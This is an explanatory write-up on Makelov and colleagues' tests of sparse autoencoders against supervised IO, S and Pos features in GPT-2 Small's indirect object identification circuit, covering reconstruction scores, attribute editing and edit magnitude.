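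They also checked the edits with linear probes, classifiers trained to predict IO, S or Pos from the activations at a single place. After an edit from Mary to Mike, the IO probe should output Mike, and the S and Pos probes' outputs should stay the same. The probes mostly did so. These results are weaker evidence than a change in the model's output, since a probe can detect information that the model never uses. The check is also not very independent of the method, because mean features differ from zero only where a linear probe can detect the attribute.

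The supervised features are interpretable by construction, because the feature for IO = Mary is active on exactly the prompts where Mary is the IO name. Makelov and colleagues therefore tested a harder requirement, that the features make the model's internal computations easier to understand.

### How attention splits into pairs of features

A head's attention to a position depends on the dot product of the query at the receiving position and the key at the position it attends to. In GPT-2 Small both vectors have 64 coordinates, and the model divides the product by $\sqrt{64} = 8$. If the query and the key are each the sum of an average and three supervised features, the attention score is a sum of sixteen terms:

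$$\frac{q \cdot k}{8} \approx \frac18 \sum_{i}\sum_{j} q_i \cdot k_j, \qquad i,j \in \{\text{average},\ \text{IO},\ \text{S},\ \text{Pos}\}$$

For example, one term is the product of the query's vector for S = John and the key's vector for S = John. A negative value means a match between the two lowers the head's attention to that position.

Makelov and colleagues calculated these terms for attention from the word "to" to the two names at the start of the sentence. For head 10.0 (L10H0 in their notation), most terms were close to zero. The S features in the query interacted with the S features in the key at the first "John", and the Pos features interacted at both names. Both results fit Wang and colleagues' account.

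The IO features also interacted at the IO name, with a negative effect. Head 10.0 therefore lowers its attention to "Mary" as well as to "John", so Pos is the only effective signal for telling them apart. The other two name movers, 9.6 and 9.9, did not suppress the IO name in this way.

To find where the query of head 10.0 gets the IO name, Makelov and colleagues split the outputs of earlier heads into supervised features and calculated how much each feature contributed to the query. They treated the model's rescaling of the residual stream before each layer as approximately linear, because the scale varied little between prompts. The S-inhibition heads contributed S and Pos but no significant amount of IO. The IO information came from heads 9.6 and 9.9, which copy "Mary" to the final position. Head 10.0 reads it there in the next layer.

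The S and Pos results could partly reflect the choice of labels, since Makelov and colleagues took those attributes from the same account that the results support. The IO result is more persuasive because that account did not predict it. Removing either IO or S from the queries of head 10.0 changed the logit difference by about 0.5, which shows that the model depends on this information. The dot products alone don't show this. Other ways of computing the features gave attention patterns that were less sparse and harder to interpret, so the simplicity of the results depends partly on the choice of mean features.

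### The objection that people chose the attributes

All of this depends on describing prompts by IO, S and Pos. A different set of attributes might fit the model's computation equally well, and an SAE that had learned features for those attributes could do badly on tests designed around IO, S and Pos. In the 2024 version, Makelov and colleagues compare this danger to "judging a fish by its ability to climb a tree". The editing test is the most vulnerable to this problem, because each counterfactual prompt changes one of the chosen attributes. The tests of whole reconstructions don't depend on the attributes.

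The names of the attributes can also be ambiguous, because a mean feature depends only on which prompts a researcher groups together. In these templates, every ABB prompt has the repeated name second and a shorter distance between its two occurrences. Grouping prompts by "the IO name comes first" or by "the two occurrences are close together" therefore gives identical vectors, and successful edits with the Pos vectors can't show which description is right. Wang and colleagues needed other prompts, with longer openings, to find evidence that the position is relative.

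One reason to test for IO, S and Pos anyway is that people want to control them. Someone who wants to change the name a model has stored needs to know whether a dictionary makes that possible, even if it divides up the activation differently. Makelov and colleagues expect the features that models use in practical tasks to be complicated from a human point of view, so they think it is worth measuring how well those features support edits to simpler concepts. This justifies the test as a measure of usefulness, but an SAE that fails it may still describe the model correctly.

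Makelov and colleagues also tried other sets of attributes, because the success of IO, S and Pos would mean little if any sensible-looking set produced a good dictionary.

### Other ways to describe the same prompts

The standard set is the independent parametrization, with separate vectors for IO, S and Pos. The main alternative, the coupled parametrization, has no separate Pos vectors. Instead, it gives each name one vector for ABB and another for BAB in each role, IO and S. It is more flexible because the difference between the ABB and BAB vectors can differ between Mary and Mike. If the model stored names and order in some combined form, the coupled parametrization should fit better.

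The coupled version can always reproduce the independent one by including half of the Pos vector with each name:

$$u_{\text{IO}=\text{Mary},\,\text{ABB}} = u_{\text{IO}=\text{Mary}} + \tfrac12 u_{\text{Pos}=\text{ABB}}, \qquad u_{\text{S}=\text{John},\,\text{ABB}} = u_{\text{S}=\text{John}} + \tfrac12 u_{\text{Pos}=\text{ABB}}$$

Adding the two gives the Mary, John and ABB vectors of the independent version. Mean features would not produce this split, because the average over prompts with Mary as IO and the order ABB contains the whole Pos vector. The corresponding average for John also contains it, so adding the two averages would count Pos twice. Makelov and colleagues used least squares for the comparison.

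The fitted coupled dictionary behaved much as this calculation suggests. The independent reconstructions explained between 91% and 100% of the variance in the coupled ones, averaged by class of head and type of activation. The vectors also had a similar structure. If each name's vectors include half of the same Pos vectors, subtracting its BAB vector from its ABB vector should give the same direction for every name, that of the difference between the two Pos vectors. Makelov and colleagues measured this with cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. The similarities were significant wherever an activation represented both the name and Pos, whereas random vectors with 64 coordinates typically have similarities of about 1/8 in size.

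This is fairly good evidence that names and order make separate contributions. It doesn't test for an interaction between the IO and S names like the one in the worked example, because neither parametrization can express one. The independent version is also more convenient for editing, because changing Pos takes one exchange, whereas the coupled version requires replacing both names' vectors.

Another natural choice is to label the first, second and third names in the sentence. Makelov and colleagues found that this approximates the model's behaviour poorly, even though the three names determine IO, S and Pos. Part of the reason is that each vector in this dictionary depends on a single name, while the difference between ABB and BAB depends on whether the third name repeats the second or the first. Across the dataset, every name is equally common in each of the three places under both orders,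 so the reconstructions have the same average for ABB as for BAB. They therefore cannot contain a general signal for position, which the S-inhibition heads mainly rely on.

A set of attributes can therefore hold all the relevant information and still fail, which makes the success of IO, S and Pos more meaningful. However, the number of possible descriptions is enormous, and the coupled version is close to the independent one, so the comparisons rule out some bad choices but don't show that every good choice would resemble this one.

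### Useful dictionaries with different features

Makelov and colleagues describe several dictionaries that an SAE could reasonably learn instead of their supervised one. In one, the model represents a name as a large vector for its usual gender plus a small correction for the individual name. Changing Mary to Mike then takes two exchanges, and changing Mary to another woman's name takes one, so this dictionary is nearly as convenient as the supervised one. But comparing the vectors directly would be misleading. If the gender vector has length 3 and the correction for Mary is perpendicular to it with length 1, the cosine similarity between that correction and the full Mary vector is only $1/\sqrt{10}$ (about 0.32). Makelov and colleagues tried adding gender vectors to their own dictionary and found no benefit.

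In another, each vector belongs to a pair of names and each name belongs to two pairs. With three IO names, the pairs are Mary and Mike, Mike and Alex, and Alex and Mary. The dictionary represents Mary as the sum of the two vectors whose pairs include her:

$$u_{\text{Mary}} = v_{\text{Mary, Mike}} + v_{\text{Alex, Mary}}, \qquad v_{\text{Mary, Mike}} = \tfrac12\big(u_{\text{Mary}} + u_{\text{Mike}} - u_{\text{Alex}}\big)$$

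The other pair vectors follow the same pattern, and the sums reproduce all three names exactly. To change Mary to Mike, the researcher removes the vector for Alex and Mary, adds the one for Mike and Alex, and keeps the one for Mary and Mike. With more names arranged in a circle, two names that aren't neighbours share no vector, so the edit replaces two vectors with two others. This edit is still small and doesn't change S or Pos.

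No single vector in this dictionary stands for Mary. If the three name vectors are perpendicular and equally long, the vector for the pair Mary and Mike has a cosine similarity of about 0.58 with each of those two names' vectors. Comparing the prompts on which features are active does not solve the problem either. The pair vector is active on every Mary prompt, so its recall for "IO = Mary" is 100%. But if the names are equally common, half of the prompts on which it is active are Mike prompts, so its precision is 50%. Its F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, is therefore 0.67. This is below the threshold of 0.8 that Makelov and colleagues use in most of their evaluations, even though the label "Mary or Mike" would fit the vector perfectly.

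Makelov and colleagues report that their SAEs, whether trained on IOI prompts or on general text, resembled a dictionary of small, overlapping groups of names more than any other possibility they considered. These SAEs would have failed a test that required a separate latent for each name, no matter how well they could be used to edit names.

Allowing for different features might also reward a useless dictionary. An SAE with a separate latent for every combination of IO, S and Pos would need 216 × 215 × 2 = 92,880 latents. It could reconstruct every prompt with a single active latent, apart from variation that the attributes don't cover. Exchanging that latent for another would change Mary to Mike without affecting S or Pos, but it would also replace the entire description of the prompt. A test that counts exchanged latents would give this dictionary a perfect score, so an editing test also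 has to measure how much of the reconstruction each exchange removes.

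## Testing whether reconstructions preserve the task

A dictionary that loses the information GPT-2 Small needs for IOI is a poor description of how the model does the task, even if its latents are easy to interpret. Makelov and colleagues therefore begin by testing the reconstruction as a whole. The sufficiency test replaces the true activations with their reconstructions and measures how much of the model's performance remains. The necessity test removes the reconstructions, keeps the reconstruction error, and measures how much performance is lost. Both tests work the same way for supervised features and SAEs because they need only the reconstruction $\hat a(p)$, not labels for individual latents.

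### The two scores

Let $L_{\text{clean}}$ be the average logit difference in the unmodified model, and let $L(v)$ be the average when the researcher replaces the activation $a(p)$ with $v$ on every prompt. The sufficiency score is

$$\text{sufficiency} = \frac{L(\hat a)}{L_{\text{clean}}}$$

For the necessity test, the researcher replaces the activation with the dataset average $\bar a$ plus the reconstruction error:

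$$a(p) \;\leftarrow\; \bar a + \big(a(p) - \hat a(p)\big)$$

If the reconstruction holds everything about the prompt that matters for the task, the error adds nothing useful, and the model should do as badly as it does under mean ablation. The score measures how close it comes to that:

$$\text{necessity} = 1 - \frac{\big|L(\bar a + a - \hat a) - L(\bar a)\big|}{\big|L_{\text{clean}} - L(\bar a)\big|}$$

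Suppose the logit difference is 3.3 in the unmodified model, 3.0 with the reconstructions, 0.3 under mean ablation and 0.6 with the average activation plus the reconstruction error. Sufficiency is 3.0/3.3, or 0.91. Necessity is 1 − |0.6 − 0.3|/|3.3 − 0.3|, or 0.90, because the error restores a tenth of the logit difference that mean ablation removes. An error that lowered the logit difference to 0.0 would give the same necessity score, because the formula penalises departures from mean ablation in either direction.

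A perfect reconstruction scores 1 on both tests. A dictionary that outputs the average $\bar a$ for every prompt has a necessity of 0, because adding its error to the average gives back the original activation. Its sufficiency in this example is 0.3/3.3, or about 0.09.

A dictionary can also do well on sufficiency and badly on necessity. Vanilla SAEs tend to make their latents too weak. If one recovered exactly half of each activation's deviation from the average, the error would contain the other half, so the two tests would insert identical activations. If half the signal is enough to keep the name movers from attending to the repeated name, the logit difference might be 2.8 in both tests. Sufficiency would then be 0.85, but necessity would be only 0.17 because the error also carries enough signal for the task.

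Both scores are hard to interpret when mean ablation reduces the logit difference only slightly. When Wang and colleagues mean-ablated the three name movers, backup heads compensated and the logit difference fell by only 5%. If the drop were similar here, a dictionary that output only the average would have a sufficiency of 0.95. The denominator of the necessity score would be about 0.17, so a change of 0.1 in the logit difference would move the score by 0.6. This is a good reason to intervene on a whole cross-section at once, including the backup name movers, as Makelov and colleagues do.

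Both scores also use averages over prompts, so a few prompts with very large logit differences could dominate them. Makelov and colleagues found that the logit differences were concentrated near their means, which makes this unlikely.

### Why mean ablation is the stricter baseline

Mean ablation is a fair target for the necessity test because it keeps what all IOI prompts have in common. If the model fails, it is because it lacks information about the particular prompt.

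The choice of baseline also affects the "loss recovered" scores that researchers report for SAEs. Suppose a model's prediction loss is 3.0 normally, 3.4 with reconstructions, 4.0 under mean ablation and 7.0 under zero ablation. The reconstructions recover (7.0 − 3.4)/(7.0 − 3.0), or 90% of the loss, when measured from zero ablation, but the same reconstructions recover (4.0 − 3.4)/(4.0 − 3.0), or 60%, when measured from mean ablation.

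The lower figure is more informative because an SAE can supply the average through its constant offset, without using any latents. An SAE that supplies only the average scores zero on the mean-ablation scale. Makelov and colleagues used this scale throughout their SAE training, so their percentages look worse than those of researchers who measured against zero ablation.

### The SAEs they tested

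Makelov and colleagues trained a separate SAE for each query, key, value or output they studied. They trained task SAEs only on activations from IOI prompts, and full-distribution SAEs on activations from OpenWebText, an open recreation of the web text OpenAI used to train GPT-2. The table compares the vanilla SAEs of both kinds with the supervised dictionary.

| | Supervised features | Task SAEs | Full-distribution SAEs |
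|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | 20,000 IOI prompts | 20,000 IOI prompts | 250 million activations from OpenWebText |
| Dictionary size | 434 vectors | 1,024 latents | 8,192 latents |
| Active per activation | 3 | Under 25 in most SAEs | 2 to 12 in most SAEs |
| Recovered relative to mean ablation | Not used for training | Over 80% of the IOI logit difference in most SAEs | 40% to 90% of the loss on OpenWebText in most SAEs |

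The supervised dictionary has 434 vectors because each of the 216 names needs one as IO and one as S, and Pos needs two. A task SAE has 1,024 latents, 16 times the activation's 64 dimensions, which is more than enough to learn the same features. A full-distribution SAE has 8,192, or 128 times the activation's dimensions.

The full-distribution dictionaries were effectively smaller than their nominal size because many of their latents were dead, meaning almost never active. Makelov and colleagues discarded any latent that was active less than once per million activations, and report that 20% to 90% of latents were dead, depending on the SAE. At 90%, only about 820 of the 8,192 latents remain, fewer than a task SAE starts with. The researchers had tried to prevent this by resetting dead latents partway through training, and did the same for the task SAEs every 500 passes through the data.

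Makelov and colleagues also tuned the task SAEs more thoroughly than the full-distribution SAEs. Task SAEs take little compute to train, so the researchers could try several L1 penalties for each one and save versions at different stages of training. They then picked the version with the best balance between the number of active latents and the recovered logit difference. In early experiments on the name movers' queries, the dictionary size and the L1 penalty mattered most, while the batch size affected only how fast training converged. For the full-distribution SAEs, they started with one L1 penalty everywhere and retrained with another only where the results looked bad, for example because almost no latents were active. Their main aim was to find out whether the tests could distinguish between dictionaries, so they did not try to get the best possible performance from either kind of SAE.

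### Results across the circuit

Makelov and colleagues ran both tests on the five cross-sections for which they had predicted the effects of edits, and on the queries of the name movers and backup name movers without the keys. They plotted the scores but did not list the numbers.

The supervised features did well on both tests. This is fairly strong evidence for describing activations as a sum of IO, S and Pos vectors, because each reconstruction uses only three features at fixed strengths, and the model still does the task when it runs on these reconstructions.

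In the 2024 version of the paper, Makelov and colleagues called the vanilla task SAEs' approximation "significantly worse, but not catastrophically bad" compared with the supervised features. In the 2025 version, they simply describe these SAEs as good at sufficiency and necessity. The descriptions are compatible, since an SAE can preserve most of the task and still fall short of the supervised dictionary. At almost every individual location in the circuit, the chosen SAE brought the logit difference to within 20% of its normal value on the mean-ablation scale, but a few SAEs reconstructed their activations poorly. Such losses can add up when a researcher replaces many heads' activations at once.

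The vanilla full-distribution SAEs did clearly worse than the task SAEs, and the 2025 version does not count them as good on either test. This result matters more for anyone who hopes to use SAEs on ordinary models. People usually train SAEs on general text because they don't know in advance which tasks they will want to study.

### Whether the training data explain the gap

Makelov and colleagues hypothesize that the full-distribution SAEs did worse because IOI prompts match the IOI task much better than general text does. They point out that these SAEs also did worse when used to edit the model.

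The idea is plausible because an SAE trained on web text has to reconstruct everything a head does there, and sentences like the IOI prompts are a small part of that, while a task SAE only has to reconstruct what the head does on the task. If distinguishing Mary from Mike in these sentences requires extra active latents, the L1 penalty on the web-text SAE may outweigh the tiny improvement in average reconstruction.

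But the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the data. The two kinds of SAE also differed in size, in the number of active latents and in how carefully the researchers tuned them. Most importantly, Makelov and colleagues chose among the task SAEs partly by how much of the IOI logit difference they recovered, which is very close to what the sufficiency test measures. The full-distribution SAEs had no such advantage. Training both kinds with the same settings and choosing them by the same rule would test the hypothesis better.

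The necessity test may also put full-distribution SAEs at a disadvantage because it adds each dictionary's error to the average activation $\bar a$. The error of the supervised dictionary averages to zero over IOI prompts, so adding it leaves that average unchanged. A full-distribution SAE has an offset fitted to general text, and it may miss some of what all IOI prompts have in common. The missed part ends up in the SAE's error, so the test adds it to an average that already contains it. The resulting activation may be unlike anything the model normally produces. Some of the lost score could come from this double counting rather than from information about the names that the SAE failed to capture. The sufficiency test doesn't have this problem, and the full-distribution SAEs did poorly there too.

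### What the scores predict about editing

If reconstruction scores predicted how well an SAE's latents can change one attribute at a time, the more laborious editing tests would be unnecessary. In follow-up experiments, the same researchers checked for this relationship in task SAEs. At each place in the circuit, they took 56 versions of an SAE, from 14 training stages at each of four L1 penalties. They ranked the versions by the average number of active latents, by the share of the logit difference recovered relative to mean ablation, and by editing success, then measured how well the rankings agreed.

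Versions with fewer active latents tended to give better edits. So did versions that recovered more of the logit difference, but that relationship was weaker and less regular.

The researchers measured an edit's success by the distance between the edited activation and the true counterfactual activation, not by the token the model predicted. They described this distance as a stand-in for the effect on the model's predictions, but an edit could be close to the target and still miss a small component the model relies on, or be further away because of a difference that doesn't affect the predictions. The 56 versions are also not independent, since they come from only four training runs at each place.

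One reason for the result may be that the two training scores trade off against each other. In a later set of task SAEs, Makelov and colleagues found that the weakest L1 penalty recovered close to 100% of the logit difference but left about 20 to 30 latents active on each prompt. The strongest penalty left three or four, about as many as the supervised dictionary uses. An edit that can exchange only a couple of latents needs each one to account for a substantial part of the activation, and two out of 25 will usually account for too little to turn Mary into Mike. The advantage of sparse SAEs may therefore come partly from the limit on edit size, and a test that allowed more exchanges might favour them less.

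Reconstruction quality may also matter less because the edits start from the true activation, so only errors in the difference between the original and counterfactual prompts affect the result.

Similarly, full-distribution SAEs with fewer active latents generally did better on the IOI tests, even when they recovered less of the loss on OpenWebText. So a researcher who picks the SAE with the best reconstruction may pass over one that is more useful for control.

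### Why good reconstruction does not imply separate attributes

Sufficiency and necessity scores depend on the dictionary only through its reconstructions, $\hat a$. Two dictionaries that produce the same reconstructions therefore get the same scores, no matter how differently they divide the reconstructions into latents.

In an extreme case, 128 latents can reconstruct an activation with 64 coordinates exactly, without any learning. Each coordinate gets two latents, one active when the coordinate is positive and the other when it is negative. Both scores are then 1, but the latents are just the raw coordinates, which SAEs are supposed to improve on. If IO, S and Pos all affect the same coordinates, changing the name means changing most of the latents, each of which also carries some information about the other two attributes.

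This dictionary is far from sparse, but sparsity doesn't solve the problem. Take the invented vectors (2, 1) for IO = Mary, (−2, −1) for IO = Mike, (0, 2) for ABB and (0, −2) for BAB. One dictionary has these four vectors and uses two of them for each prompt. Another has a single vector for each combination:

| | ABB | BAB |
|---|---|---|
| Mary | (2, 3) | (2, −1) |
| Mike | (−2, 1) | (−2, −3) |

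The second dictionary gives identical reconstructions with only one active vector, so it is sparser and scores just as well. But changing Mary to Mike in an ABB prompt means replacing its only active vector, (2, 3), with (−2, 1). This replaces the whole description of the prompt, as in the dictionary of 92,880 combinations.

In a footnote to the 2024 version, Makelov and colleagues make the same point about the limits of these tests. They include the tests because a dictionary that does badly on them has failed at something basic. The gap between reconstruction and separation is also a practical problem. The vanilla task SAEs preserved the task well, but Makelov and colleagues found them much worse than the supervised features at editing single attributes.

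## Testing control by exchanging a few features

To change the IO name with supervised features, a researcher subtracts the Mary vector from an activation and adds the Mike vector. An SAE has no latent labelled "IO = Mary" and may spread that information over several latents, so the researcher first has to work out which ones to exchange. Makelov and colleagues do this by comparing the SAE's latent activations on two prompts that differ only in the attribute they want to change.

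### The edit step by step

Suppose the original prompt has Mary as the IO name and the counterfactual prompt has Mike.

1. Run the model on both prompts and save the original activation $a_s$ and the counterfactual activation $a_t$ at every location in a cross-section.
2. Encode both activations with the SAE for that location. This gives the latents active on each prompt and their strengths.
3. Choose at most $k$ latents to remove from $a_s$ or add to it. Removed latents must be active on the Mary prompt, and added latents must be active on the Mike prompt. Each keeps the strength it has there.
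4. Run the model on the Mary prompt again with the edited activations at every location in the cross-section, and record the token it predicts.
5. Run the Mary prompt once more with the true activations from the Mike prompt in the same places. The edit succeeds if the model predicts the same token in both runs.

Edit accuracy is the share of edits that succeed. The limit $k$ applies to each activation separately. For example, there are 11 name movers and backup name movers, so an edit to their outputs with $k = 2$ can change up to 22 latents in total.

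Step 5 compares the edited model's predictions with those it makes when given the true activations, which may differ from the correct completion. In a Pos edit, "Mary" is the right answer to both prompts, but patching the wrong position into the S-inhibition heads often makes the model answer "John". A good Pos edit should cause the same mistake on the same prompts. An edit that always made the model answer "John" would lose accuracy on prompts where the model still answers "Mary" after the true patch.

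Edit accuracy compares only the top token, so it doesn't measure how far ahead of the other tokens it is. A matching token also doesn't prove that the edit worked through the model's usual mechanism, because some edits act through a normally inactive pathway (the "subspace patching illusion").

### How to choose the latents

Let $P$ be the set of latents active on the original prompt, with strengths $f_i$, and let $Q$ be the set active on the counterfactual prompt, with strengths $g_i$. The researcher looks for a set $R$ to remove and a set $A$ to add that bring the edited activation as close as possible to the counterfactual one:

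$$\min_{R\subseteq P,\; A\subseteq Q,\; |R\cup A|\le k}\ \Big\lVert a_s-\sum_{i\in R} f_i\,d_i+\sum_{i\in A} g_i\,d_i-a_t\Big\rVert_2$$

Makelov and colleagues call this method interpretation-agnostic because it uses only the distance between activations, not what the latents mean. In the 2024 version, they defend this partly by arguing that human interpretations can be subjective and that latents nobody can interpret may still be useful for control.

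Finding the best sets is NP-hard, so no known method does it quickly in every case as the number of latents grows. Makelov and colleagues therefore use a greedy search, which builds the edit one change at a time, choosing the change that helps most at each step.

For example, suppose an SAE represents the Mary activation as its constant offset plus three perpendicular vectors. The Mary vector has length 2, and the John and ABB vectors have length 1. On the Mike prompt, a new perpendicular vector of length 2 replaces the Mary vector. If the reconstructions are exact, the two activations are $\sqrt 8 \approx 2.8$ apart. Removing the Mary latent lowers the distance to 2, and adding the Mike latent lowers it to 0. Removing the John latent first would raise the distance to 3, so the search does not remove it.

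Now suppose the SAE splits each name over two perpendicular latents of length $\sqrt 2$. The full edit removes two latents and adds two. With $k = 2$, the search stops after two of these four changes, when the activations are still a distance of 2 apart. SAEs that represent names through overlapping groups are likely to have this problem, so larger values of $k$ are also worth trying.

Greedy search can also miss the best edit. Suppose the edit needs to add (2, 0) and the available vectors are (1.5, 0), (1, 1) and (1, −1). The last two add up to (2, 0). But the search takes (1.5, 0) first because it is the best single choice, and adding either of the others then makes the result worse. With $k = 2$, trying every pair would be feasible, since even 25 different active latents on each prompt give only 1,225 pairs. The published results may therefore slightly understate what the SAEs can do,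 especially those with many active latents.

The second, interpretation-aware method ranks latents by F1 score, which measures how well a description such as "IO = Mary" matches the prompts on which a latent is active. To change Mary to Mike, the researcher removes the highest-scoring latents for "IO = Mary" from those active on the original prompt, then adds the highest-scoring latents for "IO = Mike" from those active on the counterfactual prompt.

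In the 2025 version, this method removes $k/2$ latents and adds $k/2$. The formula in the 2024 version allows up to $k$ removals and up to $k$ additions, so the same $k$ can mean twice as many changes.

With $k = 2$, the interpretation-aware method removes one latent and adds one, just as a supervised edit does. The interpretation-agnostic method can also remove two latents or add two. Both methods take the strengths of the added latents from the counterfactual activation, so they need the counterfactual prompt, whereas supervised edits need only the labels. Someone who had the counterfactual prompt could patch in its activation without using an SAE. The test therefore measures whether an SAE's latents can express a small, targeted change, but it doesn't supply a ready-made way to control a model.

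### Edit magnitude

If $k$ is large enough, an edit can exchange every active latent. The edited activation then contains the whole reconstruction of the counterfactual activation, and the model will usually respond as intended if that reconstruction is good. But this says nothing about whether the SAE separates IO from S and Pos. Makelov and colleagues therefore also measure how much of the original reconstruction an edit removes. Each active latent has a weight:

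$$w_i=\frac{(f_i\,d_i)\cdot(\hat a-b_{\text{dec}})}{\lVert \hat a-b_{\text{dec}}\rVert_2^2}$$

The weights of the active latents add up to 1, because their vectors add up to $\hat a-b_{\text{dec}}$. Edit magnitude is the total weight of the latents that the edit removes.

In the example with perpendicular vectors of length 2, 1 and 1, the squared length of the sum is 4 + 1 + 1 = 6. The weights are therefore 4/6, 1/6 and 1/6, or about 0.67, 0.17 and 0.17. Removing the Mary latent gives an edit magnitude of 0.67.

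Weights can fall outside the range from 0 to 1 when the vectors aren't perpendicular. If one latent contributes (3, 0) and another (−1, 0), their weights are 1.5 and −0.5. This matters little in practice. Makelov and colleagues found that 31% of the weights in their task SAEs were negative, but the negative ones averaged only −0.002. In the supervised dictionaries, 10% were negative, with an average of −0.037. Weights above 1 were rarer and fell outside the range by even less.

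Edit magnitude exposes the dictionary with a separate latent for each of the 92,880 combinations of IO, S and Pos. Exchanging one latent for another gives it almost perfect edit accuracy, but every edit removes the entire reconstruction:

| Edit | Magnitude with separate latents for IO, S and Pos | Magnitude with one latent per combination |
|---|---|---|
| IO, from Mary to Mike | 0.67 | 1 |
| S, from John to Alex | 0.17 | 1 |
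| Pos, from ABB to BAB | 0.17 | 1 |

None of the SAEs that Makelov and colleagues trained had nearly this many latents, but a smaller SAE could still combine some attributes. A task SAE has 1,024 latents, more than enough for each of the 216 × 2 = 432 combinations of S and Pos to have its own. In the example, a Pos edit with such an SAE would have a magnitude of 0.33 instead of 0.17, because it would also remove and replace the information about S.

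A magnitude of 0.67 would be right for an IO edit in this example but far too high for a Pos edit, so Makelov and colleagues compare each magnitude with that of the corresponding supervised edit. In a plot in the 2024 version, a score of 0 means that the SAE edit removes as much weight as the supervised edit, and 1 means that it removes all of it. If the supervised edit removes 0.2 and the SAE edit removes 0.6, the score is (0.6 − 0.2)/(1 − 0.2), or 0.5.

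Edit magnitude counts only removals, so an edit that uses both its changes to add latents has a magnitude of zero, even though it puts new information on top of the old. In follow-up work, the researchers noted that added and removed weights were of similar size on average, so such edits are probably uncommon.

The measure also doesn't show which information an edit removes. At the name movers' outputs, S and Pos have little effect on the answer, so an IO edit could damage both without lowering edit accuracy. It is therefore useful that Makelov and colleagues also applied linear probes to edits made with topK SAEs, comparing the S and Pos probes' outputs with the original values.

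### The first results, from May 2024

Makelov and colleagues first tested vanilla task SAEs, limiting edits to two, four or six latents. They plotted the accuracies but did not list the numbers. Editing with these SAEs worked for Pos and, to a small extent, for IO, but it required changing more latents than editing with the supervised dictionary. The most successful edits also removed more weight than supervised edits, but did not overwrite the whole reconstruction.

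The S edits were harder to judge because a true S edit often leaves the model's prediction unchanged. If it changes the prediction on only 5% of prompts, doing nothing has an edit accuracy of 95%, and a dictionary that edits S perfectly can gain only five points. The gap between doing nothing and the supervised edit was often within the margin of error. It was larger at the name movers' queries, but the SAE edits failed there.

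For IO and Pos, the 2024 version also reports accuracy on a scale where 0 is the accuracy with no intervention and 1 is the accuracy with the supervised edit. If accuracy is 60% with no intervention, 90% with the supervised edit and 72% with the SAE edit, the rescaled score is (72 − 60)/(90 − 60), or 0.4. In this example, an SAE edit with 72% accuracy gives less than half the improvement of the supervised edit.

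To check whether the SAEs had learned anything useful for editing, Makelov and colleagues also trained task SAEs whose decoder vectors stayed fixed at their random starting values. Such an SAE can still learn when to use each random vector and how strongly. This control is reasonably demanding because, with 1,024 random vectors in 64 dimensions, the one closest to any given direction typically has a cosine similarity of about 0.4 with it. The frozen-decoder SAEs still did much worse than ordinary task SAEs, so the learned directions help with editing.

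The vanilla full-distribution SAEs, whose directions were learned from 250 million web-text activations, gave about as little control over IOI as the frozen-decoder SAEs, which had random directions and an encoder trained on IOI prompts. Edits with the full-distribution SAEs often had to change 32 or more latents to have a statistically significant effect, and sometimes changing 32 was not enough. They also removed far more weight than supervised edits, in some cases nearly all of it.

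The failures with 32 latents suggest that, in addition to poor separation, these SAEs lose much of the difference between the original and counterfactual prompts. On web text, most of them had only 2 to 12 latents active per activation. If the numbers are similar on IOI prompts, a limit of 32 is enough to exchange all the active latents. The edit could then insert the SAE's whole reconstruction of the counterfactual activation, so a failure would mean that the reconstruction lacks the needed information. This fits the poor sufficiency scores of the full-distribution SAEs.

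For the task SAEs, choosing latents by F1 score was not much worse than the interpretation-agnostic method. Edits with the full-distribution SAEs again had to change many latents to have a noticeable effect. Makelov and colleagues concluded in May 2024 that both kinds of SAE were worse than supervised features for controlling the model.

### Why the verdict changed

In June 2024, the researchers reported follow-up experiments with a more favourable result. They said their first choice of SAEs had been unfair because they had based it on sparsity and recovered logit difference. They now picked, from the 56 versions at each place, the SAE whose edited activations came closest to the true counterfactual ones. They also improved the training, for example by lowering the learning rate towards the end, and tried gated SAEs.

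The better search greatly improved the vanilla SAEs, but they still fell well short of the supervised features in edit accuracy. Gated SAEs came close to the supervised features, and in some cases did better, while exchanging only two latents. Their edits removed more weight than supervised edits, but not drastically more. Choosing latents by F1 score gave noticeably worse results.

They later added topK SAEs, fixed at three active latents. For this comparison they used only the last checkpoint of every SAE, but still picked the best L1 penalty at each place for the vanilla and gated SAEs. The topK SAEs did better overall than the gated SAEs, except in interpretation-aware edits of IO.

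In the 2025 version, Makelov and colleagues therefore describe gated and especially topK task SAEs as competitive with supervised features at $k = 2$, particularly when latents are chosen without regard to their interpretation. Vanilla task SAEs remain markedly worse, and vanilla full-distribution SAEs are worse still. The more favourable assessment applies only to SAEs trained on IOI prompts. They trained topK SAEs on general text only for another task in a smaller model.

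Shrinkage may explain part of the difference between the architectures. If a vanilla SAE gives the Mary and Mike latents half the strength they should have, the edit removes only half of the Mary vector and adds only half of the Mike vector, which leaves equal amounts of each in the activation. Gated and topK SAEs should be less prone to shrinkage.

Exchanging more latents wouldn't fix shrinkage, since every latent would still be too weak. This fits the finding that raising $k$ to four or six helped the vanilla SAEs only slightly. But some of these SAEs had up to 25 latents active, so exchanging six may not have been enough.

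### Which edits the favourable result covers

The main comparison in the 2025 version covers one IO edit, at the outputs of the name movers and backup name movers, and five Pos edits in different parts of the circuit. The IO edit shows that an SAE can exchange one name for another. It is a weaker test of separation, because these outputs mainly carry the IO name and probably contain little about S or Pos that an edit could disturb.

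The Pos edits are better for this purpose because many of the edited activations also encode S. But Pos has only two values, so an SAE that edits Pos well could still edit names poorly in activations that encode several attributes. An IO edit to the queries of head 10.0, which encode IO, S and Pos, would be a harder test.

One of the five Pos edits is probably also an easy test. It changes the queries and keys of the name movers together, which should do little harm according to the circuit, because the two still match. If so, making no edit would also score well. The main comparison doesn't show scores for no intervention, so it is hard to tell how much of an SAE's accuracy comes from the edit.

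The researchers left out S edits because making no edit works almost as well. This is sensible for most of the circuit, but it also leaves S edits untested at the name movers' queries, the one place where the first experiments had found a clear failure on S. The result for gated and topK SAEs therefore doesn't show whether these SAEs fixed that failure.

### How much the SAEs were fitted to the test

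A more serious concern is that the researchers chose SAEs in the follow-up by how close edited activations came to the counterfactual ones, the same distance that the search for latents minimises. This distance is also closely related to edit accuracy, so using it to pick the best of 56 versions at each place will tend to raise the final score. Nobody could do the same for a task without known attributes, because the measure requires counterfactual prompts.

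This selection affects the comparison with supervised features more than the comparison between architectures, since the vanilla SAEs went through the same selection and still did worse. The supervised dictionary also involved selection, because Makelov and colleagues had tried several sets of attributes and ways of computing the vectors and kept the ones that worked best. But computing mean features doesn't require choosing a penalty or checkpoint.

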